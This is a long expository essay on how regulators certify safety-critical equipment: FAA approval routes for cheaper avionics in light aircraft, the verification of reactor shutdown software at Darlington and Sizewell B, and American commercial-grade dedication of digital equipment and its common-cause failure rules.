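EAA tested the D10A in its own Cessna 172 while the FAA observed, and Dynon verified the unit against a new ASTM standard, F3153. That standard, *Standard Specification for Verification of Avionics Systems* (2015), covers only the behaviour of the whole unit. The manufacturer lists the unit's intended functions, then writes test scenarios for them, each with starting conditions, inputs, steps, expected results and pass criteria. For an attitude indicator, a simple scenario might be to tilt the unit by 30 degrees and compare the displayed angle with the true one.

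Nobody has to inspect the code. ASTM excludes software development assurance from the standard and warns against using it where a regulator requires such assurance. Stone defended this approach for the Garmin G5, a small electronic display, arguing that the G5 is simple and there is little need to "get under the hood". This is a return to how the FAA treated mechanical instruments. It is reasonable for a simple instrument with backups, but an instrument could pass every test scenario and still have a fault that appears only after an unusual sequence of inputs.

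Garmin, too, had first sold the G5 for experimental aircraft. AIN's *Garmin G5 EFIS STC'd for Certified Aircraft* (2016) reported that in July 2016 the company obtained an STC covering 562 aircraft models at once. The D10A's list of approved models grew more gradually. It began with a few Cessnas and Pipers, and by January 2017 it also included Beechcraft, Mooney and other models.

In March 2016, the FAA created an easier route to approval for equipment that no regulation requires. Under its *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), the maker chooses an industry standard, subject to the FAA's agreement, and certifies that its product complies. The safety evaluation is based on what would happen if the equipment failed, however unlikely that is. If the consequences are no worse than minor, the maker usually doesn't need an FAA audit.

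In return, the equipment must not replace the aircraft's required equipment, and it may have to be labelled as not for use as a primary instrument. An owner could therefore add a NORSEE attitude indicator beside the old one, but replacing the old one required another approval, such as the STCs for the D10A and G5. NORSEE approval does not cover equipment for airliners.

AOPA describes another FAA concession, for the autopilot makers TruTrak and Trio, which had previously supplied only the experimental market. The FAA had applied the same production standard to parts for a Cessna 172 and a Boeing 737. It then began to account for the smaller risk in light aircraft, which could save a new entrant millions of dollars. But AOPA also complained that the FAA was still deciding mostly case by case, so companies could not predict what it would require for a new product.

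### What happened to prices

The Garmin G5 is the closest comparison of two versions of one product. According to Trescott, in *Low Cost, Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument*, the experimental version starts at $1,199. Garmin (2016) announced the approved version at $2,149, which is $950, or about 79 per cent, above that starting price.

However, the approved G5's price included an installation kit, a backup battery and the STC. AVweb's *Garmin Announces STC For Its Experimental G5 Flight Instrument* (2016) noted that the approved G5 nonetheless lacked the experimental version's autopilot interface and glideslope data, which helps a pilot follow the correct descent path to a runway. Buyers also had to have a Garmin dealer install it.

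More importantly, neither version had a TSO, so the $950 does not measure the cost of full certification. The displays that owners could buy before 2016 are a rough guide, and AOPA puts those at $10,000–20,000 before installation. But they were often larger and did more than a G5, so certification explains only part of the difference. Plane & Pilot cites a presentation that claimed prices differed by more than five to one between glass panels (the electronic displays that replace dials) "with comparable functionality", but it does not identify the products.

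Dynon's prices suggest that the lighter route adds little to the cost of an instrument. The D10A sold for under $2,300, and EAA charged its members $100 for the STC. In 2017 Dynon announced that it would also sell its much larger SkyView HDX system for certified aircraft. Kitplanes' *Dynon announces Dynon Certified* (2017) reported that the equipment would cost about $16,000 in a Cessna 172, the same as the experimental version, and that the STC would add $2,000, or an eighth of the equipment price.

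### The rules catch up

The FAA allowed the D10A and G5 in certified aircraft without changing any regulation. It later made a larger reform with *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), which took effect on 30 August 2017. The old rules classified small aeroplanes by weight and engine type. As light aircraft became faster and more complex, the FAA added stricter requirements, often borrowed from the airliner rules, which also came to apply to simple aircraft.

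An advisory committee had told the FAA that certification costs were keeping new technology out of small aircraft. Manufacturers avoided novel designs because the FAA would have to write special conditions for them, which took time and made costs unpredictable. The committee thought detailed design rules were a major barrier to making new and existing aircraft safer.

The revised rules state the safety result that a design must achieve. To show that a design achieves it, manufacturers may use industry standards, such as ASTM's, or propose their own method. The FAA based the change on what it calls the safety continuum, meaning that it weighs the level of safety against the burden on society of achieving it, across very different kinds of aircraft. It also simplified approval for low-risk additions such as carbon monoxide detectors and weather displays.

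The FAA estimated that the new rules would cost $3.9 million and bring $27.8 million in benefits, including $9.9 million in cost savings. Those savings are about equal to what Stone said it might cost to obtain a TSO for a single product. The two figures measure different things, since the FAA was mainly estimating the cost of certifying aeroplanes, but its estimate does not suggest that it expected the new rules to greatly change the industry's finances.

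Details that used to be in the regulations are now often in ASTM standards. In 2025 the FAA accepted a set of these standards as a way to comply with 65 sections of the small-aircraft rules, in some cases adding its own provisions.

The most recent change expands the light-sport category, which the FAA created in 2004 for simple aeroplanes. Manufacturers of these aircraft follow industry standards and do not need TSOs for the instruments. The Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule removes the category's weight limit and admits faster aircraft with more seats and retractable landing gear. The FAA's *US Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Improvements* describes the enlarged category as a "safe alternative" to amateur-built aircraft.

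The FAA published MOSAIC in July 2025, but its rules for certifying new aircraft took effect only on 24 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reported that eight days earlier the FAA had accepted the necessary ASTM standards, including requirements for flying at night and in cloud. The FAA has not yet accepted a standard for aircraft with simplified flight controls. MOSAIC's effects on prices and accident rates are still largely unknown.

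### Tablets in the cockpit

Pilots also use a consumer product that never went through any of these approvals, the electronic flight bag. It is a tablet or other device that holds the charts and manuals pilots used to carry on paper. The FAA's *Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) sets out how private pilots can use one, and the aviation blog Jetwhine (2024) quotes the main conditions. A tablet may show charts, landing procedures and the aircraft's handbook, and calculate weight and balance. It cannot replace required navigation, communication or surveillance equipment, and what it shows must be equivalent to the paper it replaces.

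A tablet needs no certification in this role because it replaces a book, not an instrument. A private pilot can use one without the FAA's permission. The FAA does regulate how commercial operators use tablets. They need its permission, and iPad Pilot News' *Advisory Circular Updated for the Authorization of Electronic Flight Bags* explains that they must set up a programme covering matters such as operating procedures and training.

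As tablets have improved, pilots have been allowed to use them for more tasks. Until 2017, commercial pilots could display their own aircraft's position on a tablet's moving map only while taxiing. iPad Pilot News' *New EFB guidance allows commercial operators to display own-ship on iPad* (2017) reported that they could now do so in flight if the aircraft also had a suitable installed display.

Losing a tablet in flight can still cause problems. The Plane & Pilot columnist was entering cloud on an approach to Crescent City, California, when his iPad reset itself and left him without the landing procedure. His required instruments still worked, but he has carried paper copies ever since.

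### Whether cheaper instruments make flying safer

The FAA's case for easier approval starts with the poor reliability of existing instruments. According to its 2015 policy, vacuum-driven attitude indicators fail after a few hundred hours on average. Kenny reports that piston singles flew 90 to 120 hours a year between 2001 and 2010, so an indicator that lasts 300 hours would need replacing about every three years. These indicators often fail gradually, and the pilot may follow a false reading before noticing the fault. In most small aircraft, one vacuum source drives both the attitude and heading indicators, with no backup (FAA, 2022).

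A less reliable instrument can therefore make the whole fleet safer if enough people buy it. In an invented example, old indicators fail every 500 hours on average. A certified replacement fails every 10,000 hours but is so expensive that only one owner in ten buys it. An uncertified one fails every 5,000 hours, and half of owners buy it. The fleet averages about 1.8 failures per 1,000 hours if only the certified replacement is on sale, and 1.1 if only the uncertified one is.

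The argument is good, but it depends on what each buyer would otherwise have done. An owner who replaces a worn-out gyroscope gains, while one who would have paid for the certified display loses a little. How an instrument fails also matters, because a blank screen is much easier to recognize than a steady display of the wrong angle. The FAA thought electronic indicators were better at checking themselves for errors, but it said only that they "may" last substantially longer and gave no figure for reliability.

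Dynon relied on experience, reporting in *EFIS-D10A Now STC Approved* (2016) that more than 15,000 experimental and light-sport aircraft already flew with its displays. If each flew 50 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 750,000 hours annually. A year without a dangerous failure would give 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below about one in 250,000 hours. This falls far short of the airliner target of one in a billion, but it would be far better than a vacuum gyroscope's rate. However, the 15,000 aircraft used various Dynon products, and we would also need to know that owners reported every failure.

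50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site, reported that the D10A's approval puzzled some established avionics makers, which had paid for TSOs and now faced a competitor that could sell to the same owners without one. The Plane & Pilot columnist objected on safety grounds. He thought certified equipment was more reliable, and recalled a portable GPS that once placed him hundreds of miles from his true position. But his examples were a handheld GPS and an iPad, which are weak evidence about a G5 installed in a panel.

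The accident studies compare glass panels with traditional dials rather than certified instruments with uncertified ones. The NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) found that glass panels had not yet improved safety as expected. AVweb's account of the study lists 141 accidents in conventional aircraft, 23 of them fatal, and 125 in glass-panel aircraft, 39 of them fatal. The magazine Aviation Safety gave fatal accident rates of 0.43 per 100,000 hours for conventional aircraft and 1.03 for glass-panel aircraft.

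Kenny, writing for AOPA's Air Safety Institute, argued that the NTSB had not allowed for the fast new designs from Cirrus and Columbia, which arrived at the same time as glass cockpits and whose accidents were more often fatal. His data for 2001 to 2010 show how much this matters. The rates below are his counts of fatal accidents divided by his estimates of years in service.

| Aircraft | Instruments | Fatal accidents | Years in service | Fatal accidents per 1,000 years in service |
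|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older designs | Dials | 91 | 84,852 | 1.07 |
| Older designs | Glass | 16 | 22,788 | 0.70 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | Dials | 6 | 3,105 | 1.93 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | Glass | 43 | 23,853 | 1.80 |
| All of these | Dials | 97 | 87,957 | 1.10 |
| All of these | Glass | 59 | 46,641 | 1.26 |

Glass has the higher rate overall but the lower rate in each group, because about half of the glass flying was in the more dangerous designs, compared with 4 per cent of the flying with dials. The difference for Cirrus and Columbia means little, since it is based on only six fatal accidents with dials. Years in service are a crude measure, because some aircraft fly much more than others. Kenny also found that glass aircraft had more accidents during take-offs and landings, and he could not identify most older aircraft whose owners had switched to glass.

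Even a perfect version of this study would not settle the argument about certification, because all of its aircraft were certified and fairly new, while the FAA was concerned with old gyroscopes in old aircraft. Kenny left out amateur-built aircraft because he had no data on their equipment. Plane & Pilot says there is no evidence that instruments without a TSO have contributed to accidents, but that is weak reassurance if nobody knows which aircraft had them. The FAA's 2016 policy on non-required equipment recommended setting up, "when practical", a database of units shipped and users' reports of how they performed.

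## Reactor shutdown software at Darlington and Sizewell B

Reactor shutdown software may run for years without a real emergency, so a nuclear regulator cannot wait for users' reports to learn whether it works. Around 1990, regulators in Canada and Britain had to decide in advance whether they could trust computers to shut down the reactors at Darlington, near Toronto, and Sizewell B, in Suffolk.

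A reactor protection system compares sensor readings of quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and neutron levels with set limits. If a reading is out of range, the system trips the reactor, meaning it stops the chain reaction. The system does not run the plant. At Darlington, a separate computer handles routine control, as Lawford and Wassyng explain.

The software can therefore be small. *Parnas Tables*, a set of slides by Kelly, a retired engineer who helped check the Darlington code, gives a typical calculation, which multiplies a reading by a constant and checks whether the result lies between two limits. The program repeats a short cycle 15 to 20 times a second and needs little human input. Shutdown software also has an advantage over flight-control software, because a reactor has a safe state, while an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If a shutdown computer detects a fault in itself,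 it can trip the reactor, which loses some electricity production.

### The dispute at Darlington

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. They use different computers and programming languages, and different teams developed them. Each system has three channels and shuts the reactor down when two of the three signal a trip.

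Darlington's shutdown systems were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software. The operator, Ontario Hydro, expected computers to save about C$1 million compared with hard-wired logic, according to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. They interviewed the operator, the developer, the regulator's reviewer and two outside experts in 1992. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), had said it did not object in principle to using computers, but it asked for a system as simple as earlier ones.

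The AECB's doubts grew. A 1985 audit found that the developers were not always following their own plan, and the AECB was concerned that they had started coding before issuing the specification. In 1987 its reviewers found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the software implemented the requirements correctly. Nobody had shown that the program was unsafe, but outsiders could not easily check its safety.

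The AECB hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario. He recommended rewriting the software using information hiding, in which each module conceals one design decision. If engineers later replace a sensor, for example, they should have to change only the module that deals with it. Ontario Hydro and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), refused, arguing that the existing code had a good test history and that a rewrite might introduce new faults.

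That argument was reasonable, but Ontario Hydro's internal review found in November 1988 that the software fell short of its original design standards. By then a major rewrite would have seriously delayed the station. In January 1989 Parnas proposed inspecting the existing code instead.

### Comparing the code with the specification

Parnas, Asmis and Madey (1991), in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, describe a systematic way for reviewers to compare a program's behaviour with the engineers' specification. At Darlington, the specification and the code first had to be put into the same tabular form.

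Under an invented rule for a pressure sensor, the system must trip when the pressure reaches 10.0 units and may reset only when it falls to 9.8 or below. Between those values it keeps its last decision, so a reading hovering near the limit does not make it switch back and forth. A programmer who wrote "more than 10.0" instead of "at least 10.0" would get the results in the last column.

| Pressure | What the specification requires | What the code does |
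|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or below | No trip | No trip |
| Above 9.8 but below 10.0 | Keep the last decision | Keep the last decision |
| Exactly 10.0 | Trip | Keep the last decision |
| Above 10.0 | Trip | Trip |

Tests at 9.5 and 10.5 would miss this mistake, but the table exposes it because its rows must cover every possible pressure.

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how three teams divided the work. One turned the English requirements into tables. A second derived a table from each routine in the code, eliminating intermediate variables so that only inputs, outputs and, where necessary, their previous values remained. A third, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables and analysed every difference. Ontario Hydro's safety staff then decided whether each difference mattered, and the programmers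 changed the code only if it did.

Richard Taylor, a consultant who reviewed the work for the regulator, the AECB, redid many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro when his results differed.

All this was done by hand, with Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. Kelly shows a 433-line routine that averages neutron detector readings. Only 34 of its lines are executable and most of the rest are comments, yet its tables filled about 21 pages. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders.

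The participants disagreed about what the review had achieved. Parnas said that it found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem and that they had needed the proofs only to get the licence. Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code tables, thought the proofs had made people examine the code closely, which nobody outside the development group had done before. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements, thought that writing the requirements as tables was worthwhile but that the proofs added little.

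Kelly's harsher criticism is that the exercise made the plant no safer and neglected the compiler, the timing and the small kernel of software beneath the main program. The reviewers could not settle such questions with the tables, but they did analyse concurrent processes separately, and Ontario Hydro also ran random tests. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the work was successful but expensive, and that it led to code changes in a few cases where safety was at issue.

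### What Darlington cost, and the second version

Craigen and colleagues report that the inspection took an estimated 35 person-years. The shutdown computer systems cost about C$16 million including hardware, and a quarter of that, C$4 million, was spent on verification.

The usual count of the Darlington code is about 26,000 lines, with 20,000 in FORTRAN or Pascal and 6,000 in assembler, a language close to machine code. At 220 working days a year, the inspectors checked about 3.4 lines per person per day. That is near the bottom of the 2009 estimates of 3–12 lines for level A avionics, which covered both writing and checking the software. The comparison is rough because people counted the Darlington code in different ways. Ontario Hydro later counted about 22,000 lines for the first shutdown system, of which only some 2,500 were executable.

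The delay cost far more than the inspection. Each month without a licence cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, and the shutdown software held up the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps as much as a year. That comes to between C$40 million and C$240 million. However, Parnas pointed out that the station also had problems with vibration and bearings, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

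Kelly puts the cost of verification much higher, at more than $18 million, and says that more than $30 million was spent without improving safety. His $18 million seems to be a quick estimate based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The earlier figures are probably more reliable because they come from interviews, two years after the event, with the people in charge, but neither set is an audited account.

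The AECB granted a full-power licence in February 1990. In its letter, the AECB accepted the software for the time being but called it "unsuitable in the longer term" and required a redesign. Until then Ontario Hydro could make no changes, because even a small one might have meant repeating the whole inspection.

For the second version, engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables before they wrote the code. They could then check the design against the requirements and the code against the design, two much smaller jobs than the original comparison. The builders of the software for Paris metro line 14 also verified their work during development. The Darlington engineers specified some constants as ranges, so that a later change within the range would not require a new proof. They also adopted information hiding, as Parnas had originally advised.

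The regulator followed the new process from the start, so it did not have to check everything at the end. Instead, it examined in detail a slice of the finished software that the developers could not predict. Wassyng and colleagues consider this much more effective than the 1989 inspection. Wassyng is hardly a neutral judge, since he worked on both versions, but he knows better than most how bad the first inspection was, because Ontario Hydro hired him for six weeks and he stayed for nearly ten months.

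The experience also made some managers wary of software. Craigen and colleagues found that some were putting off replacing hard-wired equipment with computers, even where the change made engineering and economic sense, because they feared uncontrollable licensing costs. Ontario Hydro had considered going back to hard-wired logic at Darlington, but getting the equipment would have taken a year.

### The larger program at Sizewell B

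The computerized primary protection system at Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines of code and roughly as much configuration data. The code alone was about as long as ten novels, based on the average of 10,000 lines per novel given in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers.

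The Sizewell B software was so long partly because it did more than compare readings with fixed limits. According to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, its tasks included calculating the power produced per metre of fuel, looking for misaligned control rods, and estimating how close the cooling water was to boiling in a way that would leave the fuel poorly cooled.

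As at Darlington, much of the checking came after the code had been written. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes an analysis using MALPAS, a British set of static analysis tools. Analysts first translate the code into the tools' own language. The tools can then find code that can never run, variables that the program uses before setting, and the inputs that affect each output. They can also work out the result of each path through a routine. For the pressure rule above, they would list the conditions and the decision under each, much as the Darlington teams did by hand. An analyst could then compare the list with the specification.

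Littlewood and colleagues write that such tools could analyse only part of a programming language and handled concurrent processes poorly, and that the translation was slow and might introduce errors. The compiler's output needed a separate check, as in avionics. Ward cites work by two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, on showing that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code.

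A minister told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate did not think anyone could predict the reliability of software from its design. It therefore wanted several kinds of evidence, including compliance with international standards, independent checks during development, and a separate examination of the finished product using static analysis and tests.

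For those tests, a simulator fed the system the signals it would receive in an emergency. The tests averaged about five minutes each. To be 99 per cent confident that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the testers need about 4,600 tests without a failure, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.01.

| Failures per demand | Tests needed without a failure | Time at five minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
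| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 440 years |

The times are for one simulator running day and night. Littlewood and colleagues thought testing might, at considerable expense, support a claim of about 10⁻⁴, but nothing much stronger.

### How a second system reduced the burden of proof

Sizewell B needed its primary system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The software could have such a modest target because the plant also had a hard-wired secondary system, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

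If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Showing by testing that the software alone meets that figure would take 440 years, compared with 16 days for its own target.

According to Hansard (1989), the primary system was to protect against all the faults considered in the design, and the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones. The secondary system is most useful against frequent faults. If a fault happens once in ten years, the primary system alone would leave the reactor unprotected about once in 10,000 years, while both systems together would leave it unprotected about once in 100 million years. If a fault happens once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone brings the figure down to once in ten million years.

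But, as with separately written programs, the failures may not be independent. Suppose that one emergency in 100 is unusually difficult, perhaps because the readings change in a way the engineers did not foresee. The primary system fails in a tenth of these and the secondary in a hundredth, and neither fails in any other emergency. Their overall failure rates are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. But the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁷ expected if the failures were independent. This is because the primary fails only in difficult emergencies, when the secondary is also much more likely to fail.

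The probability that both systems fail is the probability that the primary fails, multiplied by the probability that the secondary fails given that the primary has. Engineers can test each system separately, but the conditional probability is very hard to measure because it concerns only the rare demands on which the primary fails.

Adding identical channels helps even less against software faults. The primary system had four channels and tripped the reactor if at least two signalled a trip. If each channel's hardware independently failed once in 100 demands, three or more would fail on only about four demands in a million, but a fault in their shared software could disable all four. Daly and Orme (1992) found in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that common-mode failures, not random ones, limited the reliability that could be claimed for each system. American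 rules on common-cause failure address the same danger.

Doubts about the independence of different programs apply more to Darlington, where both shutdown systems relied on software, than to Sizewell B. Each Darlington system had to be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the two failed independently, both would be unavailable at once for less than a millionth of the time, but they used the same list of possible accidents, and an omission from that list could have affected both. A very simple hard-wired system can also miss an accident that nobody thought of, but its simplicity means engineers might plausibly claim to have removed some kinds of design fault altogether.

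### The case against Sizewell B's software

Critics argued that the primary system was too large and complex for anyone to show it was safe. The study group broadly favoured computers in nuclear plants, but it gave the critics good evidence. It warned that often no one person fully understands a complex program, and that the difficulty of understanding a program generally grows faster than its size. The group also regarded calibration data as software, which suggests that counting only the 100,000 lines of code understates the problem.

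The group recommended that designers justify every function and keep the most critical ones separate from the rest. Sizewell B's designers had some reason for the extra calculations, since a limit based on the actual state of the fuel can be more precise than a fixed limit on pressure. But each calculation gave the assessors more to check. The group said that, in recent British experience, each safety function had been very expensive given "the rather modest integrity that was accepted".

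The critics were surely right that nobody could have justified claiming a failure probability such as 10⁻⁷ for this software. But the plant did not depend on such a claim, and testing could support a figure of 10⁻³. Their argument is strongest for the rare faults that only the primary system covered, because there a software error had no hard-wired backup.

Checking was feasible at both plants because the software's task was narrow and engineers could write down, for any set of readings, whether the reactor should shut down. At Darlington, a reader could become familiar with the tables in a couple of days and proficient in a couple of months. Even there, verification took a quarter of the computer budget, and the regulator then ordered the operator to redesign the software. Sizewell B had several times as much code, and its longer calculations were harder to specify and check.

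Quantifying software reliability is still difficult. A research report for ONR, Britain's current nuclear regulator, found a lack of guidance on estimating it for the models that calculate a plant's overall risk. British designs have also kept the hard-wired backup. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation*, a safety document for the newer UK EPR reactor, describes a "Non-Computerised Safety System" alongside the computerized ones.

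## American reactors and the acceptance of commercial digital equipment

Most American reactor operators kept their existing analogue equipment while regulators in Canada and Britain argued over shutdown software. An analogue protection channel represents a pressure or temperature as a varying electrical signal and uses fixed circuits to compare it with a limit, so it has no program to check. RTO Insider's *NRC Approves 1st Digital Conversion of Nuclear Plant Safety Controls* (2026) still described the American fleet as largely analogue.

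A third outcome, beside the certified and commodity tiers, is that an operator keeps repairing its existing equipment. The rules forbid operators to put unapproved software into a protection system but do not require them to buy approved software, so an operator can choose repair if approval looks slow or expensive.

### Why nuclear-grade products became scarce

Under American rules, the makers of a reactor's safety equipment are expected to run a quality assurance programme under Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50 Appendix B). Its 18 criteria include design control, purchasing, testing, record-keeping and the correction of defects. They apply to valves and computers alike, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect any company that adopts them.

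Fewer and fewer companies have thought this worthwhile. In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session* (2022), the transcript of a meeting with the agency's outside safety advisers, Eric Benner of the NRC explained that these suppliers have too few customers among reactor owners. A company that already sells to other dangerous industries can refuse to sell a reactor owner anything but its ordinary product. Benner's colleague Dinesh Taneja traced the shortage to the 1970s.

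The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that serves electricity companies, described the result in its *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996). Nuclear-grade products were expensive because a few buyers had to cover the whole cost of development. They also tended to offer fewer functions and to have short operating histories. An ordinary industrial product can have accumulated many more operating hours than one built for reactors, because more units are in use. A hundred controllers running for three years accumulate about 2.6 million hours, while 10,000 accumulate about 263 million.

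### Commercial-grade dedication, step by step

Since 1978, American rules have let a plant use an ordinary product in a safety role if someone first dedicates it. Commercial-grade dedication means checking the product until there is reasonable assurance that it will do its safety job as well as one made under Appendix B. The plant owner can do this or hire another company, but whoever does it must work under Appendix B. Much of the burden of proof therefore moves from the manufacturer to the buyer. EPRI stresses that dedication can only confirm the quality a product already has, so some products will fail however much is spent on dedicating them.

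Engineers developed the method for mechanical and electrical parts. EPRI's guideline, which the NRC accepted in 1997, extended it to equipment with software. In one of its worked examples, a hypothetical plant owner wants to use programmable logic controllers, industrial computers of the kind that run factory machinery, to replace the worn-out electronics that start emergency cooling and close isolation valves. Four channels of controllers will compare readings with limits, and two more sets will combine the results and start the equipment.

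The owner first works out what the controllers must do and how they might fail. From this it lists their critical characteristics, the properties they must have to do their safety job. EPRI sorts these into three kinds.

| Kind | Examples for the controller | Main ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Model, software version, dimensions, electrical connections | Inspection and measurement on delivery |
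| Performance | Correct logic, response time, resistance to earthquakes and electrical interference, behaviour when power or a signal fails | Tests, supported by a review of the design |
| Dependability | Quality of the software, control of changes, reporting of faults | A visit to the supplier and a review of the operating record |

The owner then chooses from four acceptance methods: special tests, a survey of the supplier, inspection during manufacture, and a review of the product's record. EPRI says that no single method is enough for digital equipment, and that many devices need all of them except inspection during manufacture. An inspector who watches workers assemble a controller learns little about software written years earlier.

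In the example, the owner's first choice is a controller it already uses elsewhere in the plant. But the manufacturer is reluctant to disclose design details. When it repairs a unit, it also installs its latest software without explaining the changes in enough detail for a nuclear customer. The manufacturer will not change this practice for such a small market, so the owner rejects the product.

A second manufacturer agrees to cooperate in return for payment and a promise of confidentiality. The owner's team visits the manufacturer for a week. The manufacturer now has a sound development process, but it wrote much of the controller's software before that process existed. Programmers had reviewed one another's work without keeping records. The team therefore interviews the people who know the old code, reads samples of it and traces some features from requirement to test. The team also asks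 other customers about their experience.

A good operating record counts only if other customers used the same modules and functions in similar conditions, and the manufacturer heard about their failures. Ten thousand controllers on packing lines could run for years without receiving the combination of readings that occurs in a reactor accident.

The failure analysis shows that the controller detects many of its own faults but only records them internally. A purchaser relying on the manufacturer's reputation would have missed this. Nobody in the control room will know about the faults unless the owner's program reads those records and sounds an alarm, so the owner adds the alarms.

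This manufacturer also insists on installing its newest software during repairs, but it agrees to report every change. The owner writes the approved version number into each purchase order, so that a different version will prompt a new evaluation. Finally, the owner records the evidence and the reasons for its judgements in enough detail for a similarly qualified engineer to reach the same conclusion. The dedication covers only the uses that the owner has examined, so the same controller needs another check if it is used in a system that requires a faster response.

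Simpler devices need far less work. In another of EPRI's examples, an owner replaces a meter with a digital indicator that has one function and thousands of units in service. The owner buys three, tests them, reviews the record and does not visit the factory.

### The dispute over common-cause failure

Dedication deals with whether a single controller is good enough. EPRI's hypothetical owner uses the same model throughout its emergency system, so the harder question was what would happen if all the controllers failed at once.

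Redundancy works well against scattered hardware faults. Charles Brown, an NRC adviser, described how a manufacturer might make 10,000 electronic parts, test 100 and accept the whole lot if no more than three fail. With these illustrative numbers, a lot with 5 per cent faulty parts would pass about a quarter of the time. The faulty parts would end up in different devices, so the other channels would probably still work, whereas a software fault is in every copy of the software.

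In 1994 the operator of Turkey Point, in Florida, found a software fault in its sequencers, which start emergency equipment in the right order. If a real emergency signal arrived while a sequencer was testing itself, the sequencer could ignore it. All the plant's sequencers had the fault, which came from a feature meant to make them more dependable.

Digital equipment can also cause problems that analogue equipment could not. It is attractive partly because one controller can do the work of several older devices. But Thomas and Scarola (2018) warn in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, that a common-cause failure can then create a plant event that nobody has analysed. Several pumps and valves that used to fail separately might all malfunction together.

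The NRC settled its policy on common-cause failure in 1993, after its staff had raised the issue in SECY-93-087, a paper on new reactor designs. An applicant had to assess whether such a failure could defeat the protection system. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, it had to assume such a failure and show that the plant would still cope. If the failure would disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of protection that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the safety computers.

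The Commission limited these demands because it regarded a common-cause software failure as less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. Applicants could use realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones, and the backup could be good ordinary equipment rather than safety-grade equipment.

The hypothetical owner in EPRI's example can meet the policy without buying a second automatic system. The owner's engineers think a common-cause failure is very unlikely, but they assume one happens and calculate that the operators could start the emergency equipment by hand in time. For an accident that developed too fast for the operators, the owner would have to buy an automatic backup and test and maintain it for decades, much as Sizewell B does with its hard-wired secondary system.

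The NRC had good reason not to accept a judgement of "very unlikely" on its own. Testing cannot confirm that judgement when the required probability is very low, and if the judgement is wrong, every automatic channel may fail during the event it is meant to handle.

### What the operators objected to

Twenty-five years after that policy, Thomas and Scarola called digital qualification "a major impediment" to replacing unreliable and obsolete analogue systems. They used "qualification" to mean both showing that the equipment works and persuading the regulator. They singled out common-cause failure as the reason some operators had put off upgrades. Those operators were instead spending heavily on maintenance as suppliers of analogue parts disappeared. Meanwhile, cheap gas and subsidized renewables were making it harder for reactors to compete.

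Their report came from a government programme that helps existing reactors run longer, so it reflected many of the operators' concerns. It refers to "some" operators, and the approval process was surely not the only obstacle, since a plant that might close in a few years has little reason to replace its protection system under any rules. Still, the finding matches what Craigen and colleagues heard in Ontario in 1992, when managers were putting off sensible upgrades because they feared licensing costs.

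The operators' best argument is that delaying an upgrade is also a safety risk, because it keeps old equipment in service and old equipment fails too. The FAA reasoned the same way about vacuum-driven instruments in light aircraft. But the argument is weaker for reactors, because engineers know how analogue circuits usually fail, and the failures tend to affect one channel at a time. A new digital system could have far fewer individual failures and still be less safe if it had even a small chance of losing every channel at once.

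Thomas and Scarola proposed research into two ways around the problem. The first was to test simple devices in every combination of inputs and internal states. A device with 30 bits of input and memory has about a billion combinations, which would take 12 days to test at a thousand tests a second. With 64 bits, testing would take nearly 600 million years, so the method suits only very simple devices. The second was to accept that faults may remain but prevent one event from triggering them in several channels at once. For example, if a program fails whenever its internal clock reaches a certain value, engineers could start the channels on different days.

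### How the NRC changed its position

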